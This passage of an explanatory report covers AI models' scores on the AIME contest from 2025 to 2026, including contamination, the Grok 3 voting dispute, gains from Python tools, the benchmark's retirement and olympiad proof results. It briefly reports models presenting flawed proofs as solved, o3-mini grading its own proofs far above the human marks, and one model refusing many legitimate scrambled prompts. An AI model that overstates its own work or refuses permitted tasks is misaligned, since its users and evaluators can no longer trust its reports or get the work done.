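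These wider error bars show the uncertainty in estimating how well o3-mini would do on AIME problems in general. The students in the comparison took the same two exams, so the choice of problems matters less, and the main uncertainty is whether o3-mini would get the same score if it took them again. This uncertainty is smaller when the model's repeated answers to a problem agree. Suppose a model always solves 24 of the thirty problems, solves four of them half the time, and never solves the other two. Its average is 26, or 86.7%. Only the four uncertain problems can change the result, and the error bar on a score averaged over four answers per problem is about 3.3 points.

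Balunovic and colleagues checked this kind of variation on HMMT, a harder contest run by Harvard and MIT students. They sampled 100 answers per problem from each of four models and split them into 25 scores per model, each based on four answers per problem. The scores for any one model were close together.

o3-mini (high) beat the figure for the top one percent by 2.3 points, which is smaller than even an error bar of 3.3 points. It was therefore about level with the top one percent, but the test can't show that it was above them. o1 was 2.7 points below the figure, also within that error bar. The February 2025 HMMT, another new exam, adds a little evidence. o3-mini (high) scored 67.5% there, again just above the figure for the top one percent of participants (66.8%), while o1 scored only 48.3%.

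### Testing AIME 2024 for contamination

A model may score higher on an old exam than on a new one because its training data included the old exam or because the old exam was easier. Balunovic and colleagues used student scores to distinguish between these explanations.

They plotted each model as a point, with its AIME 2025 score on the horizontal axis and its AIME 2024 score on the vertical axis. They also drew a line through the scores of students at the same percentile in each year. The median student, for example, solved six problems in 2025 and five in 2024, so the line passes through about 40% on the horizontal axis and 33% on the vertical. A model that scored 40% in 2025 should have scored about 33% in 2024 if the change in difficulty affected it as it affected students. If it scored 50% in 2024, it would be 17 points above the line.

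Most models were 10 to 20 points above the line, and the researchers concluded that contamination had inflated their AIME 2024 scores. The gap between the two years was much smaller for HMMT. The researchers suggested that developers are less likely to include HMMT in training data because it is less well known.

Published scores allow a rough comparison. The 2024 figures below come from the developers, except those for DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which come from *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), an announcement by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. The 2025 figures are MathArena's.

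| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 83.6% | 86.7% | +3.1 |
| o1 | 79.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 11.7% | +2.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 70.0% | −9.8 |
| R1 distilled, 32B | 72.6% | 60.0% | −12.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0% | 3.3% | −12.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.2% | 25.0% | −14.2 |

OpenAI's three models did slightly better on the new exam, as students did, while the other four lost 10 to 14 points. Changes of two or three points are not meaningful because testers used different set-ups. But the larger drops fit the pattern in MathArena's plot, and DeepSeek's models could be expected to drop because DeepSeek had used AIME 2024 for validation.

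The most extreme point in the plot was QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model from Alibaba. Balunovic and colleagues put it nearly 60 points above the line in an early version of their paper and about 40 points above it in the current one. The model scored 33.3% in 2025, so a gap of 40 points implies that it solved roughly two-thirds of AIME 2024. But Liu and colleagues measured only 44.4% on a 45-item set based on that exam, which would put the model perhaps 17 points above the line, much like the others.

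Part of the general gap may also have an innocent explanation. All the models faced the same thirty problems each year, so if the 2025 papers suited language models less well than they suited students, nearly every model would move above the line. Across MathArena's contests, models averaged 69% on number theory and 65% on algebra, but only 49% on combinatorics. A few more combinatorics problems in 2025 would therefore have lowered models' scores without necessarily lowering students' scores. The HMMT result makes this less likely as a general explanation, but can't rule it out for the AIME.

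Contamination probably raised many AIME 2024 scores, but not enough to change the overall picture. Taking 10 to 20 points off R1's 79.8% leaves 60–70%, still well above the median student and about six times GPT-4o's score. *AI did well on the 2025 AIME*, written when only the first exam was out, found performance in line with the year before and called this reassuring. Balunovic and colleagues also wrote that the strong reasoning models' results generalised well from old competitions to new ones. Epoch AI has since used only 2025 contests in its analysis of mathematics competitions to minimise contamination.

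### Near-copies of the new problems

Eight of the AIME 2025 problems were already online in a similar form, according to Balunovic and colleagues, who searched for earlier versions with OpenAI's web research tool, Deep Research. Five are from AIME I and three from AIME II. For the first problem of AIME I, about "17" and "97" in base $b$, they found a Quora question about when $b+7$ divides $9b+7$, which is the same problem. Problem 10 of the same exam, about filling a grid of three rows and nine columns, resembles a question on a mathematics forum.

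Balunovic and colleagues judged that these eight problems were mostly easier ones and did not affect the overall results. A worst-case calculation supports this. o3-mini (high) averaged 26 correct answers out of 30. Even if it solved all eight only because it had memorised them, it still solved 18 of the other 22, or 82%. The same calculation gives 75% for o1 and 59% for R1.

The presence of similar problems online was also not enough for a model to solve these eight. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged one correct answer out of thirty, so it must have failed nearly all of them.

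### The dispute over Grok 3

xAI announced its Grok 3 models a week after AIME II and featured the new exam prominently. xAI reported that Grok 3, with its reasoning mode on, had scored 93.3%, or 28 of the thirty problems. The text of the announcement gave the method as a majority vote of 64 answers. But the accompanying chart set scores obtained by voting beside single-answer scores for OpenAI's models, as Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* describes.

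| Model | One answer | Majority vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 86.7% | |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |

With one answer per problem, o3-mini (high) scored higher than both Grok models. With the vote, Grok 3 gained 16 percentage points and appeared to lead o3-mini (high) by almost seven. On a fifteen-problem paper, that is a rise from 11.6 to 14.0 correct answers, which would move a student from several percentiles below the top to well inside the top one percent.

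An OpenAI employee publicly objected that xAI was comparing scores measured in different ways. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that xAI was following OpenAI's own practice. Data Phoenix found this defence not entirely accurate. OpenAI had also mixed the two measures, but it did so to show that o3-mini (high) with one answer beat o1 (medium) even when o1 had the benefit of a vote. xAI had given that benefit to its own model. Others in the dispute argued that no comparison would be fair without knowing how much computing power each model had used.

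The chart still shaped how people understood the release. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, a news summary, reported that the Grok reasoning models had outperformed o3-mini at high effort, but noted that they used a large, unspecified amount of computation. The blog post *Go Grok Yourself* complained that xAI had released only a handful of presumably selected benchmarks and no model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model and its tests. It also quoted a reader who had added o3's scores to a chart from xAI's livestream because xAI had left them out.

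Grok 3 was not available through an API at the time, so outside testers could not easily run the exam themselves. xAI's results were also a weaker test than MathArena's for o1, R1 and o3-mini, because the exam was already public when xAI released Grok 3, which was still in training. xAI's single-answer figures still appear sound, since Grok 3 mini scored 81.7% at high effort when MathArena later tested it, almost exactly what xAI had reported.

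## April 2025 to 2026: scores above ninety percent and the retirement of the benchmark

In February 2025, o3-mini had the best score on AIME 2025 with one answer per problem, at 86.7%, or 13 out of 15. OpenAI's o4-mini, a small reasoning model, passed ninety percent in April, and by December the company's GPT-5.2 had a reported score of 100%.

| Released | Model | Tools | Answers per problem | AIME 2025 | Out of 15 |
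|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | none | one | 86.7% | 13.0 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | none | one | 88.9% | 13.3 |
| 16 April 2025 | o4-mini (OpenAI) | none | one | 92.7% | 13.9 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | Python | one | 98.4% | 14.8 |
| 16 April 2025 | o4-mini | Python | one | 99.5% | 14.9 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | Python | vote of 8 | 100% | 15.0 |
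| July 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | none | one | 91.7% | 13.8 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | none | one | 94.6% | 14.2 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | not stated | not stated | 95.0% | 14.3 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | not stated | not stated | 100% | 15.0 |

The Gemini 2.5 Pro score comes from Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). OpenAI published the scores with Python in its April announcement, and its *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives the scores without tools for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5. The other three scores are second-hand. Runbear's *GPT-5 benchmarks*, a software vendor's blog post, gives the Grok 4 score, and Wizwand's *Reasoning Score on AIME 2025*, a page that collects published results, gives the last two.

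All of these models came out after the exam, so their developers could have trained on its problems or used them to choose between versions. The risk is smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google gives its knowledge cut-off as January 2025, a month before the exam. That model scored 92.0% on AIME 2024, five points more than on AIME 2025, although students found the 2025 papers easier. MathArena had found the same pattern in most models. When Google updated the model card in May, it dropped AIME 2024 from the results.

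### Why the released o3 scored lower

In December 2024, OpenAI published a chart showing o3 at 96.7% on AIME 2024. The version released in April 2025 seems to have scored several points lower when giving one answer per problem. Vals AI's *AIME* leaderboard, which pools the sixty problems from 2024 and 2025 and averages eight runs per model, lists the released version at 85.3%. If it had scored 96.7% on the 2024 problems, that average would imply only 74% on the 2025 problems, but OpenAI measured 88.9% on those.

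The way OpenAI counted answers probably explains most of the gap. The December figure most likely came from a majority vote. An equivalent single-answer score would be about 88%, close to the released model's score on AIME 2025.

The model had changed too. According to an April 2025 update to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was not the version ARC Prize had tested in December. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes ARC Prize's description of the new version as "tuned for chat/product use", with every compute setting smaller than the one in the December test. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said in a livestream that the company had optimised the production model more for speed and real-world use, so its benchmark results might differ. OpenAI's April announcement mentions a majority vote only for runs with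 Python, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop in score came from the new version and how much from the change in counting.

### What a Python interpreter changes

A model with a Python interpreter can write a program, run it and read the output before it answers. In OpenAI's tests, access to the interpreter raised o4-mini's score from 92.7% to 99.5% and o3's from 88.9% to 98.4%.

Problem 15 of the 2025 AIME I, about triples of numbers up to 729 whose cubes sum to a multiple of 2,187, is a good example. A short program solves it:

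```python
M = 3**7
count = [0] * M
for c in range(1, 730):
    count[c**3 % M] += 1

total = sum(count[-(a**3 + b**3) % M]
            for a in range(1, 730)
            for b in range(1, 730))
print(total % 1000)
```

For each possible remainder on division by 2,187, the loop at the top counts how many values of $c$ have a cube that leaves that remainder. For each of the 531,441 pairs $(a, b)$, the program then looks up how many values of $c$ would complete the sum. It prints the answer, 735, within a second or so. The person or model writing the program needs no theory of cubes and can skip the hardest step in the written solution, which is proving that the third number has exactly one possible value.

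Students can't even use a calculator, so these results have no comparable distribution of human scores. A 99.5% with Python does not place o4-mini above the students who scored 14 out of 15 by hand, since many of them could presumably have written the program above. OpenAI acknowledged in April that a computer makes the exam meaningfully easier and warned against comparing scores with and without tools. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) repeats the warning.

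Some problems remain hard for models even when they can run code. Balunovic and colleagues gave six models 20 recent problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require programming, and let them run code up to 20 times per problem. GPT-5 solved 55%, o4-mini 44% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 12.5%. AIME problems are easier to solve with code because they are written for students without computers, so the numbers are often small enough for a program to try every case.

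### The problems that models still missed

On AIME I, o1 and o3-mini had failed to solve the last two problems, 14 and 15. A model that always missed both and solved everything else would score 28 out of 30, or 93.3%. GPT-5 scored 95.0% in MathArena's test, with 114 correct answers out of 120. It gave only six wrong answers, so at least two of its eight attempts at problems 14 and 15 were correct.

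Problem 14 is hard for a different reason from Problem 15. It describes a convex pentagon $ABCDE$ with sides $AB=14$, $BC=7$, $CD=24$, $DE=13$ and $EA=26$, and angles of 60° at $B$ and $E$. The student must find the smallest possible total distance from a point $X$ to all five corners. This minimum has the form $m+n\sqrt{p}$, and the answer is $m+n+p$.

Minimising a sum of five distances directly leads to very messy algebra. The way out is to split the sum into two parts:

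$$(BX+EX) + (AX+CX+DX)$$

The part in the left-hand brackets is smallest when $X$ lies on the line segment $BE$, where it equals $BE = 38$. The other part is smallest at the point from which each side of triangle $ACD$ spans an angle of 120°, where it equals $19\sqrt{3}$. The side lengths make angles $AXB$ and $AXE$ both 90° at this second point, so it also lies on $BE$, which would not normally happen. One point therefore achieves both minimums, so the smallest total is $38+19\sqrt{3}$ and the answer is $38+19+3=60$.

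A model has to find the split and work out that the same point works for both parts, and careful calculation helps little until it does. With Python, it could instead search numerically for the minimum, about 70.909, then look for whole numbers that fit the required form, and get the problem right without any of the geometry.

In April 2025, o3 and o4-mini solved all thirty AIME 2025 problems using Python and a vote over eight attempts. Artificial Analysis' *AIME 2025 Benchmark*, an independent test, puts GPT-5.2 at 99.0%, an average of 0.3 problems missed out of thirty.

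### Developers' scores and independent tests

Independent scores for the main 2025 models are mostly close to those the developers reported. MathArena reports single-answer scores on AIME 2025 without tools, while Vals AI's scores also cover AIME 2024.

| Model | Developer | MathArena | Vals AI (2024 and 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.7% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| o3 | 88.9% | 89.2% | 85.3% |
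| o4-mini | 92.7% | 91.7% | 83.7% |
| Grok 4 | 91.7% | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| GPT-5 | 94.6% | 95.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 91.1% | 87.5% | 91.5% |

MathArena's scores for the first five models are within about one percentage point of the developers' scores, or roughly one answer out of 120. The gap for GPT-5 mini is about four answers, which is still small enough to be due to chance.

The agreement is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because the checks are not fully independent. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the MathArena team, explains that the team tries to reproduce a developer's figure before publishing its own, and investigates when it can't. This is reasonable, because prompts, settings and failed connections can all make a model look worse than it is, but it means a MathArena score well below the developer's gets more scrutiny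 than one that matches.

Vals AI's score for o4-mini is nine points below OpenAI's, and also below Vals AI's score for the older o3-mini (86.5%). Shorter reasoning may be the cause. OpenAI ran o4-mini at high effort, while on Vals AI's leaderboard the model used about 5,900 tokens per problem, compared with about 11,700 for o3-mini. The same leaderboard has two entries for Grok 3 mini, which scored 85.0% with 16,600 tokens and 70.6% with 5,900.

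A model's name can also cover several versions with different scores. Google reported 86.7% for the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.0% for the May version, which it had improved for programming. Google DeepMind's *Hands-on with Gemini 2.5* gives 88.0% for a later version. Runbear's comparison of GPT-5 with its rivals used the lowest of these scores, 83.0%.

### Why one-point gaps don't rank models

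*Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025), Google's announcement of the model, stated that Gemini 2.5 Pro led on AIME 2025 among models that did not use majority voting. In Google's table, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 86.7% and o3-mini scored 86.5%, a difference of 0.06 of a problem on a thirty-problem exam. MathArena had already measured o3-mini at 86.7%.

Chance alone produces larger gaps than this most of the time. Suppose two models each have a 95% chance of answering any problem correctly, and each gives four independent answers to thirty problems. The standard deviation of the difference between their totals is

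$$\sqrt{2 \times 120 \times 0.95 \times 0.05} \approx 3.4 \text{ answers}$$

or 2.8 percentage points. In about two-thirds of such tests, one of these identical models would beat the other by more than a point.

Testing models on more problems makes their rankings more precise, but the rankings remain uncertain. Balunovic and colleagues combined AIME 2025 with three other contests, for a total of 130 problems, and calculated a 95% range for each model's rank. GPT-5's range was first to fourth, and Grok 4's was first to fifth.

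The other contests also reveal differences between models that no longer showed on the AIME because it had become too easy. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini tied at 87.5% on AIME 2025, but on CMIMC, a harder contest run at Carnegie Mellon University, Gemini scored 58.1% and GPT-5 mini 83.1%. GLM 4.5, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, came second on the AIME with 93.3%, ahead of Grok 4. It scored 71.3% on CMIMC, and across the four contests it ranked between eighth and eleventh. The scores of the twelve models compared were within 12 points of one another on the AIME but spread over 32 points on CMIMC.

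### AIME 2026, the next unseen exam

Students took the 2026 exams in February, which gave testers problems that existing models could not have trained on. Wizwand's *Reasoning & General Score on AIME 2026 I* lists results from that month for AIME I. The table includes the five models released before the exam, with their AIME 2025 scores where Wizwand's other page gives them.

| Model | AIME 2026 I | Out of 15 | AIME 2025 |
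|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 93.3% | 14.0 | |
| GLM-4.7 (Z.ai) | 92.9% | 13.9 | |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 92.7% | 13.9 | 93.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 92.5% | 13.9 | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 90.6% | 13.6 | 95.0% |

The average student scored 6.26 on this paper and 6.55 on AIME II, so the models solved more than twice as many problems. The 2026 cut-off for the top one percent is not public. The 2025 cut-off was about 13, and mean scores were only slightly higher in 2026, so all five models probably scored above the 2026 cut-off.

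The three models with scores on both exams did slightly worse on the new one, by 0.4 to 4.4 points. On a fifteen-problem exam, 4.4 points is two-thirds of a problem. Familiarity with AIME 2025 may have helped a little, but it can't account for scores above ninety percent. The figures are second-hand, and the page does not describe how the testers ran the models, so the comparison is less reliable than MathArena's in 2025.

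Later scores on AIME 2026 reached 97–99%. By then the problems and answers were public, so these scores are weaker evidence than the February ones.

The exam is still useful for testing weaker models. *Seirênes* (2026), a paper on a new training method, used AIME 2026 because it came out after the models in the experiments. The method raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, from 5.3% to 17.8%. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (August 2026) also used the exam as one of its main benchmarks for comparing the Korean company's model with other open models.

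### Retirement

In April 2025, OpenAI described o4-mini's score of 99.5% with Python as close to saturating the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new o3 and o4-mini models reason with images and tools*. Later that year, Balunovic and colleagues predicted that contests with numerical answers might be saturated even without tools, possibly as early as 2026.

Vals AI has since archived its AIME test for this reason and no longer runs it on new models. In its final table, dated 16 April 2026, the top twelve models all score between 95.4% and 98.1%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is first, with about nine wrong answers out of 480. GPT-5.2 is second, 0.2 percentage points, or one answer, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro.

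MathArena has retired all its contest benchmarks, which Dekoninck and colleagues attribute to saturation and concerns about contamination. It now takes its questions from recent research papers. One benchmark, ArXivMath, requires a final answer, as the AIME does, but the answer is a new research result. In August 2026, 25 of its 57 questions came from papers that had settled an open problem. Another tests whether models notice that a statement they have been told to prove is false. The third requires formal proofs that a computer can check.

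MathArena publishes a new set of ArXivMath questions most months and retires each set after three months, to leave little time for training models on it. Researchers, unlike AIME contestants, can use computers. Since August 2026 MathArena has let models run code on ArXivMath, without internet access, because people use models this way in practice.

Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that GPT-5, which scored 95.0% on AIME 2025, would score a little under 20% across the new benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the highest-scoring model in their paper, reaches 80.6%. They made the ArXivMath questions harder in August because models were improving so quickly, but GPT-6.1 Sol still answered 90.4% of the October set correctly.

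## What a high AIME score shows about mathematical ability

A program that marks the AIME checks only the final number, so even a score of 95% is indirect evidence of how a model reasons. Balunovic and colleagues raised this objection about tests like their own. A model might reach the right number by recognising a pattern or trying every case, without a valid argument.

Blind guessing earns almost nothing on the AIME, but an informed guess can earn a full point. Problem 5 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which requires proofs, is a good example. Contestants must find every positive whole number $k$ for which

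$$\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{n}{i}^{k}$$

is a whole number for all positive whole numbers $n$. The terms $\binom{n}{i}$ are the entries in row $n$ of Pascal's triangle. Row 2 is 1, 2, 1, so for $n=2$ the expression equals $(2+2^k)/3$, which is a whole number only if $k$ is even. That rules out every odd $k$. Trying $k=4$ on the next two rows gives 41 and 362, both whole numbers, and it is natural to guess that every even $k$ works.

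The guess is correct. If an AIME problem asked how many such $k$ there are below 1,000, the guess would lead to 499 and earn the full point. On the USAMO, the guess earns little credit because the hard part is proving that every even $k$ works for every $n$.

### Proofs for the 2025 USAMO

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven reasoning models on the six USAMO problems of March 2025, starting within hours of their release. Each model wrote four solutions to every problem and was told to include all steps of the proof. The four judges had all competed for their country at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the final stage of team selection. Two of them independently marked each solution out of 7, with partial credit, making the maximum 42 points across the six problems. The judges did not know which model had written each solution, although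 anonymity was incomplete for five models added later.

The table sets some of the results beside MathArena's scores for the same models on AIME 2025.

| Model | AIME 2025 | USAMO 2025, out of 42 | USAMO 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5% | 10.3 | 25% |
| o3 | 89.2% | 9.1 | 22% |
| o4-mini | 91.7% | 8.0 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0% | 2.0 | 5% |
| o3-mini | 86.7% | 0.9 | 2% |

Seven of the eleven models scored below 5%. Only one of their 168 solutions, by Grok 3 on Problem 1, earned full marks. An updated version of R1 from May 2025 scored highest, at 30%. The four best models got most of their points from Problems 1 and 4, the easiest. On Problem 5, no model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7. The open model QwQ-32B correctly worked out that all even numbers qualify, but gave 2 as its final answer.

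o3-mini averaged 13.0 on the AIME and less than one point out of 42 on the olympiad. A student with these scores would be very unusual. The MAA chooses olympiad contestants partly by their AIME scores, which makes sense only if students who find the right answers can usually prove at least some of their results. Manish Mishra found a similar pattern suspicious in students.

The most common error the judges found was flawed logic, such as unjustified steps, though the models' algebra and arithmetic were generally good. Proofs by o3-mini frequently skipped an essential step as "trivial". Models often used the same wrong strategy in all four attempts. Their attempts almost always presented the problem as solved, whereas students usually know when they haven't solved it. The only notable exceptions were two attempts by o3 on Problem 2. Gemini 2.5 Pro's proofs often cited theorems that the judges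 could not find.

Some of these habits probably came from training. Petrov and colleagues noted that models tended to check a few small cases and then state that the pattern always holds, which can work when only the final number counts. DeepSeek had trained R1 with rewards for correct final answers and had left proofs out. Models also graded proofs poorly. When o3-mini graded its own solutions using the study's official marking scheme, it gave them 19.5 points, while human judges gave them 0.9.

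However, the USAMO problems are also much harder than the AIME's, so a model may score low because it can't find a solution rather than because it can't write proofs. Alexander Wei of OpenAI, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, estimated that top contestants need about 10 minutes for an AIME problem and 100 for an IMO problem. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* says that models such as o3-mini already seemed to have much of what they needed for many of the USAMO problems, and that minor improvements could probably be enough to solve them.

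### How the gap closed

In July 2025, four months after the USAMO, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 on that year's IMO, enough for a gold medal. About 8% of contestants win gold, according to Google DeepMind (2025). IMO coordinators graded and certified Google's result. OpenAI did not enter and instead evaluated its own model, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). But Balunovic and colleagues found that the best publicly available model scored just under 40% on the same problems.

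The MathArena team repeated its olympiad test on the March 2026 USAMO. Dekoninck and colleagues report the results below, along with each model's average on final-answer contests, which include AIME 2026 and some much harder problem sets.

| Model | Final-answer contests | USAMO 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85.8% | 74.4% |
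| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% |

GPT-5.4's score is equivalent to 40 points out of 42. GPT-5.5 did slightly better, but OpenAI released it in April, after the contest.

The grading method had changed since 2025. Three language models marked each solution, discussed any large disagreement and took the lowest of their final marks. The researchers then reviewed every solution by hand, though for two geometry problems with pages of algebra they mainly checked the faults that the models had found. This review left GPT-5.4's score unchanged and moved those of Gemini and Claude by only 0.6 points. Lenient marking therefore probably explains little of the rise.

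Official graders have also given models high marks on proof contests. On the 2025 Putnam, an undergraduate contest, a DeepSeek system scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three human participants. At the 2026 IMO, a model from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu (RedNote) earned all 42 points. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) notes that the contest requires rigorous proofs as well as answers. *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (The Standard) reports that Huawei also announced a perfect score, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved.

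The gap between final-answer and proof scores in early 2025 closed within about a year for the best models, but not for all. Even in 2026, a high final-answer score was a poor guide to how well a particular model could write proofs. In the table above, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are four points apart on final answers and 48 points apart on proofs. Gemini beat GPT-5.4 on final answers but scored 21 points lower on the olympiad.

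The best models also became less likely to claim proofs they had not found. Dekoninck and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to prove false statements taken from research papers. In 168 responses, it never claimed to have succeeded. It identified the statement as false in 77 and reported that it could not find a proof in the other 91.

By late 2026, the best models could also prove some new research results in a formal language that a computer checks. Dekoninck and colleagues drew 53 such results from recent papers for their September set. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 proved 47.2% of them, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol proved 35.8%. A human reviewer had kept only results whose proofs could reasonably be written in the formal language.

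### Altered problems

Researchers can also test whether a model understands a problem by changing it slightly. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) takes 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, whose sources include the AIME, and gives two new versions of each. The simple version has a different answer but can be solved by the same method. The hard version looks almost the same as the original but needs a different, more difficult method.

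One of the original problems is to find the probability that three people, chosen at random from ten seated around a table, are in consecutive seats. Of the 120 possible groups, 10 are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three people present in a particular order, and the first and third must each sit next to the second. There are $10 \times 9 \times 8 = 720$ possible orders. The second presenter can be any of the ten people, and the two neighbours can present in either order, so 20 orders work and the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this wrong in 10 of 20 attempts. In some of those attempts, it reduced the new condition to "three consecutive seats" and answered 1/12.

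| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |

The two reasoning models scored no lower on the simple versions, so they had not just memorised the answers. Their drop of about 16 points on the hard versions is more difficult to interpret, because those problems are meant to be harder. Huang and colleagues read 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed about 40% to applying a remembered method where it no longer worked. If that share holds for all of its errors on the hard versions, misapplying remembered methods lowered its score by eight or nine points. The sample is small, but models of that generation evidently had this problem.

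*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on problems from AIME 2024 and 2025, scrambling the text in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. The methods included spelling each word backwards, writing the problem in a zigzag across a grid, and alternating its words with those of another problem. Every prompt explained how to undo the scrambling. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely unaffected, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the prompts. The accuracy of open-weight models, which anyone can download, fell by up to 54% on average across the 13 methods and by up to 100% on some of them.

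A person could unscramble these problems with pen and paper, but language models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes reversed words unusually awkward for them. The models also had only 32,000 tokens for both unscrambling and solving, and running out counted as a failure. The results show that the open models' AIME scores depended on the problems being written normally, but they are weaker evidence that the models' mathematical ability was shallow.

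Some problems may be fragile for almost every model. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) tested whether models' correct answers survived changes to a problem. In all 20 cases where two of the four open models were compared on the same problem, both gave the same result. An ordinary score does not show such fragility, and Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, have proposed a competition to detect it from a model's internal workings.

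### Agreement across repeated answers

A student who understands a method should be able to use it again the next day. Liu and colleagues measure the equivalent for models with G-Pass@k, the probability that at least a chosen share of $k$ answers to a problem are correct. If a model has answered a problem $n$ times and got it right $c$ times, the strictest version, in which all $k$ answers must be right, is

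$$\text{G-Pass@}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over the problems. Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ of the $n$ answers.

Suppose a model gets a problem right in six of eight attempts, for an ordinary single-attempt score of 75%, and we draw four of those attempts at random. All four answers are right in 15 of the 70 possible draws, so the strictest score is 21%. At least three are right in 55 draws, or 79%, and at least two are right in every draw.

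On a set of AIME 2024 problems, o1-mini scored 62.2% when a problem counted as solved if at least eight of sixteen answers were right, 53.3% if at least twelve were, and 15.6% if all sixteen were. The steep drop between twelve and sixteen suggests that there were many problems o1-mini usually solved but occasionally got wrong. Even a model that solves a problem 95% of the time will get all sixteen attempts right only 44% of the time ($0.95^{16}$). Students don't attempt the same problem sixteen times, so there is no human score to compare.

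DeepSeek-R1 was more consistent than o1-mini on Liu and colleagues' set of recent contest and examination problems. R1 scored 81.1% when it always chose its most likely next token, and 69.5% when all sixteen attempts at a problem had to be right. Under the same requirement, o1-mini fell from an average of 74.1% to 48.3%.

Repeating a question in the same words can also make a model look more stable than it is. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested four smaller or older models on factual questions and grade-school mathematics. In 11 of 12 comparisons, rewording a question changed whether the answer was correct more often than repeating it did. On one set of factual questions, the small model Qwen-3 8B gave inconsistent answers in 6.6% of repeats and 17.2% of rewordings. Each AIME problem has only one official wording, so averaging over many runs doesn't capture this variation.

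### Exam conditions for students and models

MathArena's tests differ from a student's exam in several ways.

| Condition | Student | Model | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | three hours | no clock, but a limit on answer length | model |
| Setting | fifteen problems in one sitting | each problem separately | model |
| Attempts | one | several, averaged | neither |
| Calculator or code | no | no | neither |
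| Drawing | paper, ruler and compass | text only | student |
| Badly formatted answer | no second chance | can restate it | model |

The models' lack of a time limit probably matters most. A student has an average of 12 minutes per problem. At high effort, o3-mini averaged 14,500 tokens per problem, or roughly 11,000 words. Over fifteen problems, that adds up to the length of a long novel. Tokens don't convert into minutes in any obvious way, so it is hard to say which of o3-mini's effort settings is the fairest match for a student.

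Later olympiad results suggest that the best models don't need unlimited time. OpenAI gave its model the same two 4.5-hour sessions as contestants at the 2025 IMO, without tools or internet access. In 2026, companies that entered the IMO had to submit their models' solutions within a set time. Within these limits, a model can still write far more than a person could and work on several solutions in parallel.

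Giving models one problem at a time also helps some of them. Golikov and colleagues asked models to solve several unrelated problems in a single response and marked only the last. All the open-weight models they tested became less accurate as earlier work accumulated, though the leading commercial models were less affected. Students get tired during an exam, but they can put aside their work on one problem before starting the next.

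A majority vote over many attempts favours the model, because a student can't sit the same paper 64 times and hand in the most common answers. Averaging the scores from several attempts gives neither the model nor the student an advantage.

High scores are no longer expensive. In MathArena's 2025 tests, GPT-5 cost an average of $4.83 per contest. xAI's Grok 4 Fast cost an average of 18 cents per contest and scored 90.8% on AIME 2025 without tools or voting.

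## How many months the crossing took

Between May 2024 and January 2025, the best model's AIME score rose from far below the median qualifier's to about the level of the top one percent. The exact duration depends on which model marks the start, which score marks the finish, which exam is used, and whether models are dated by announcement or release. Defensible choices range from about three months to just over two years.

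### The duration under different definitions

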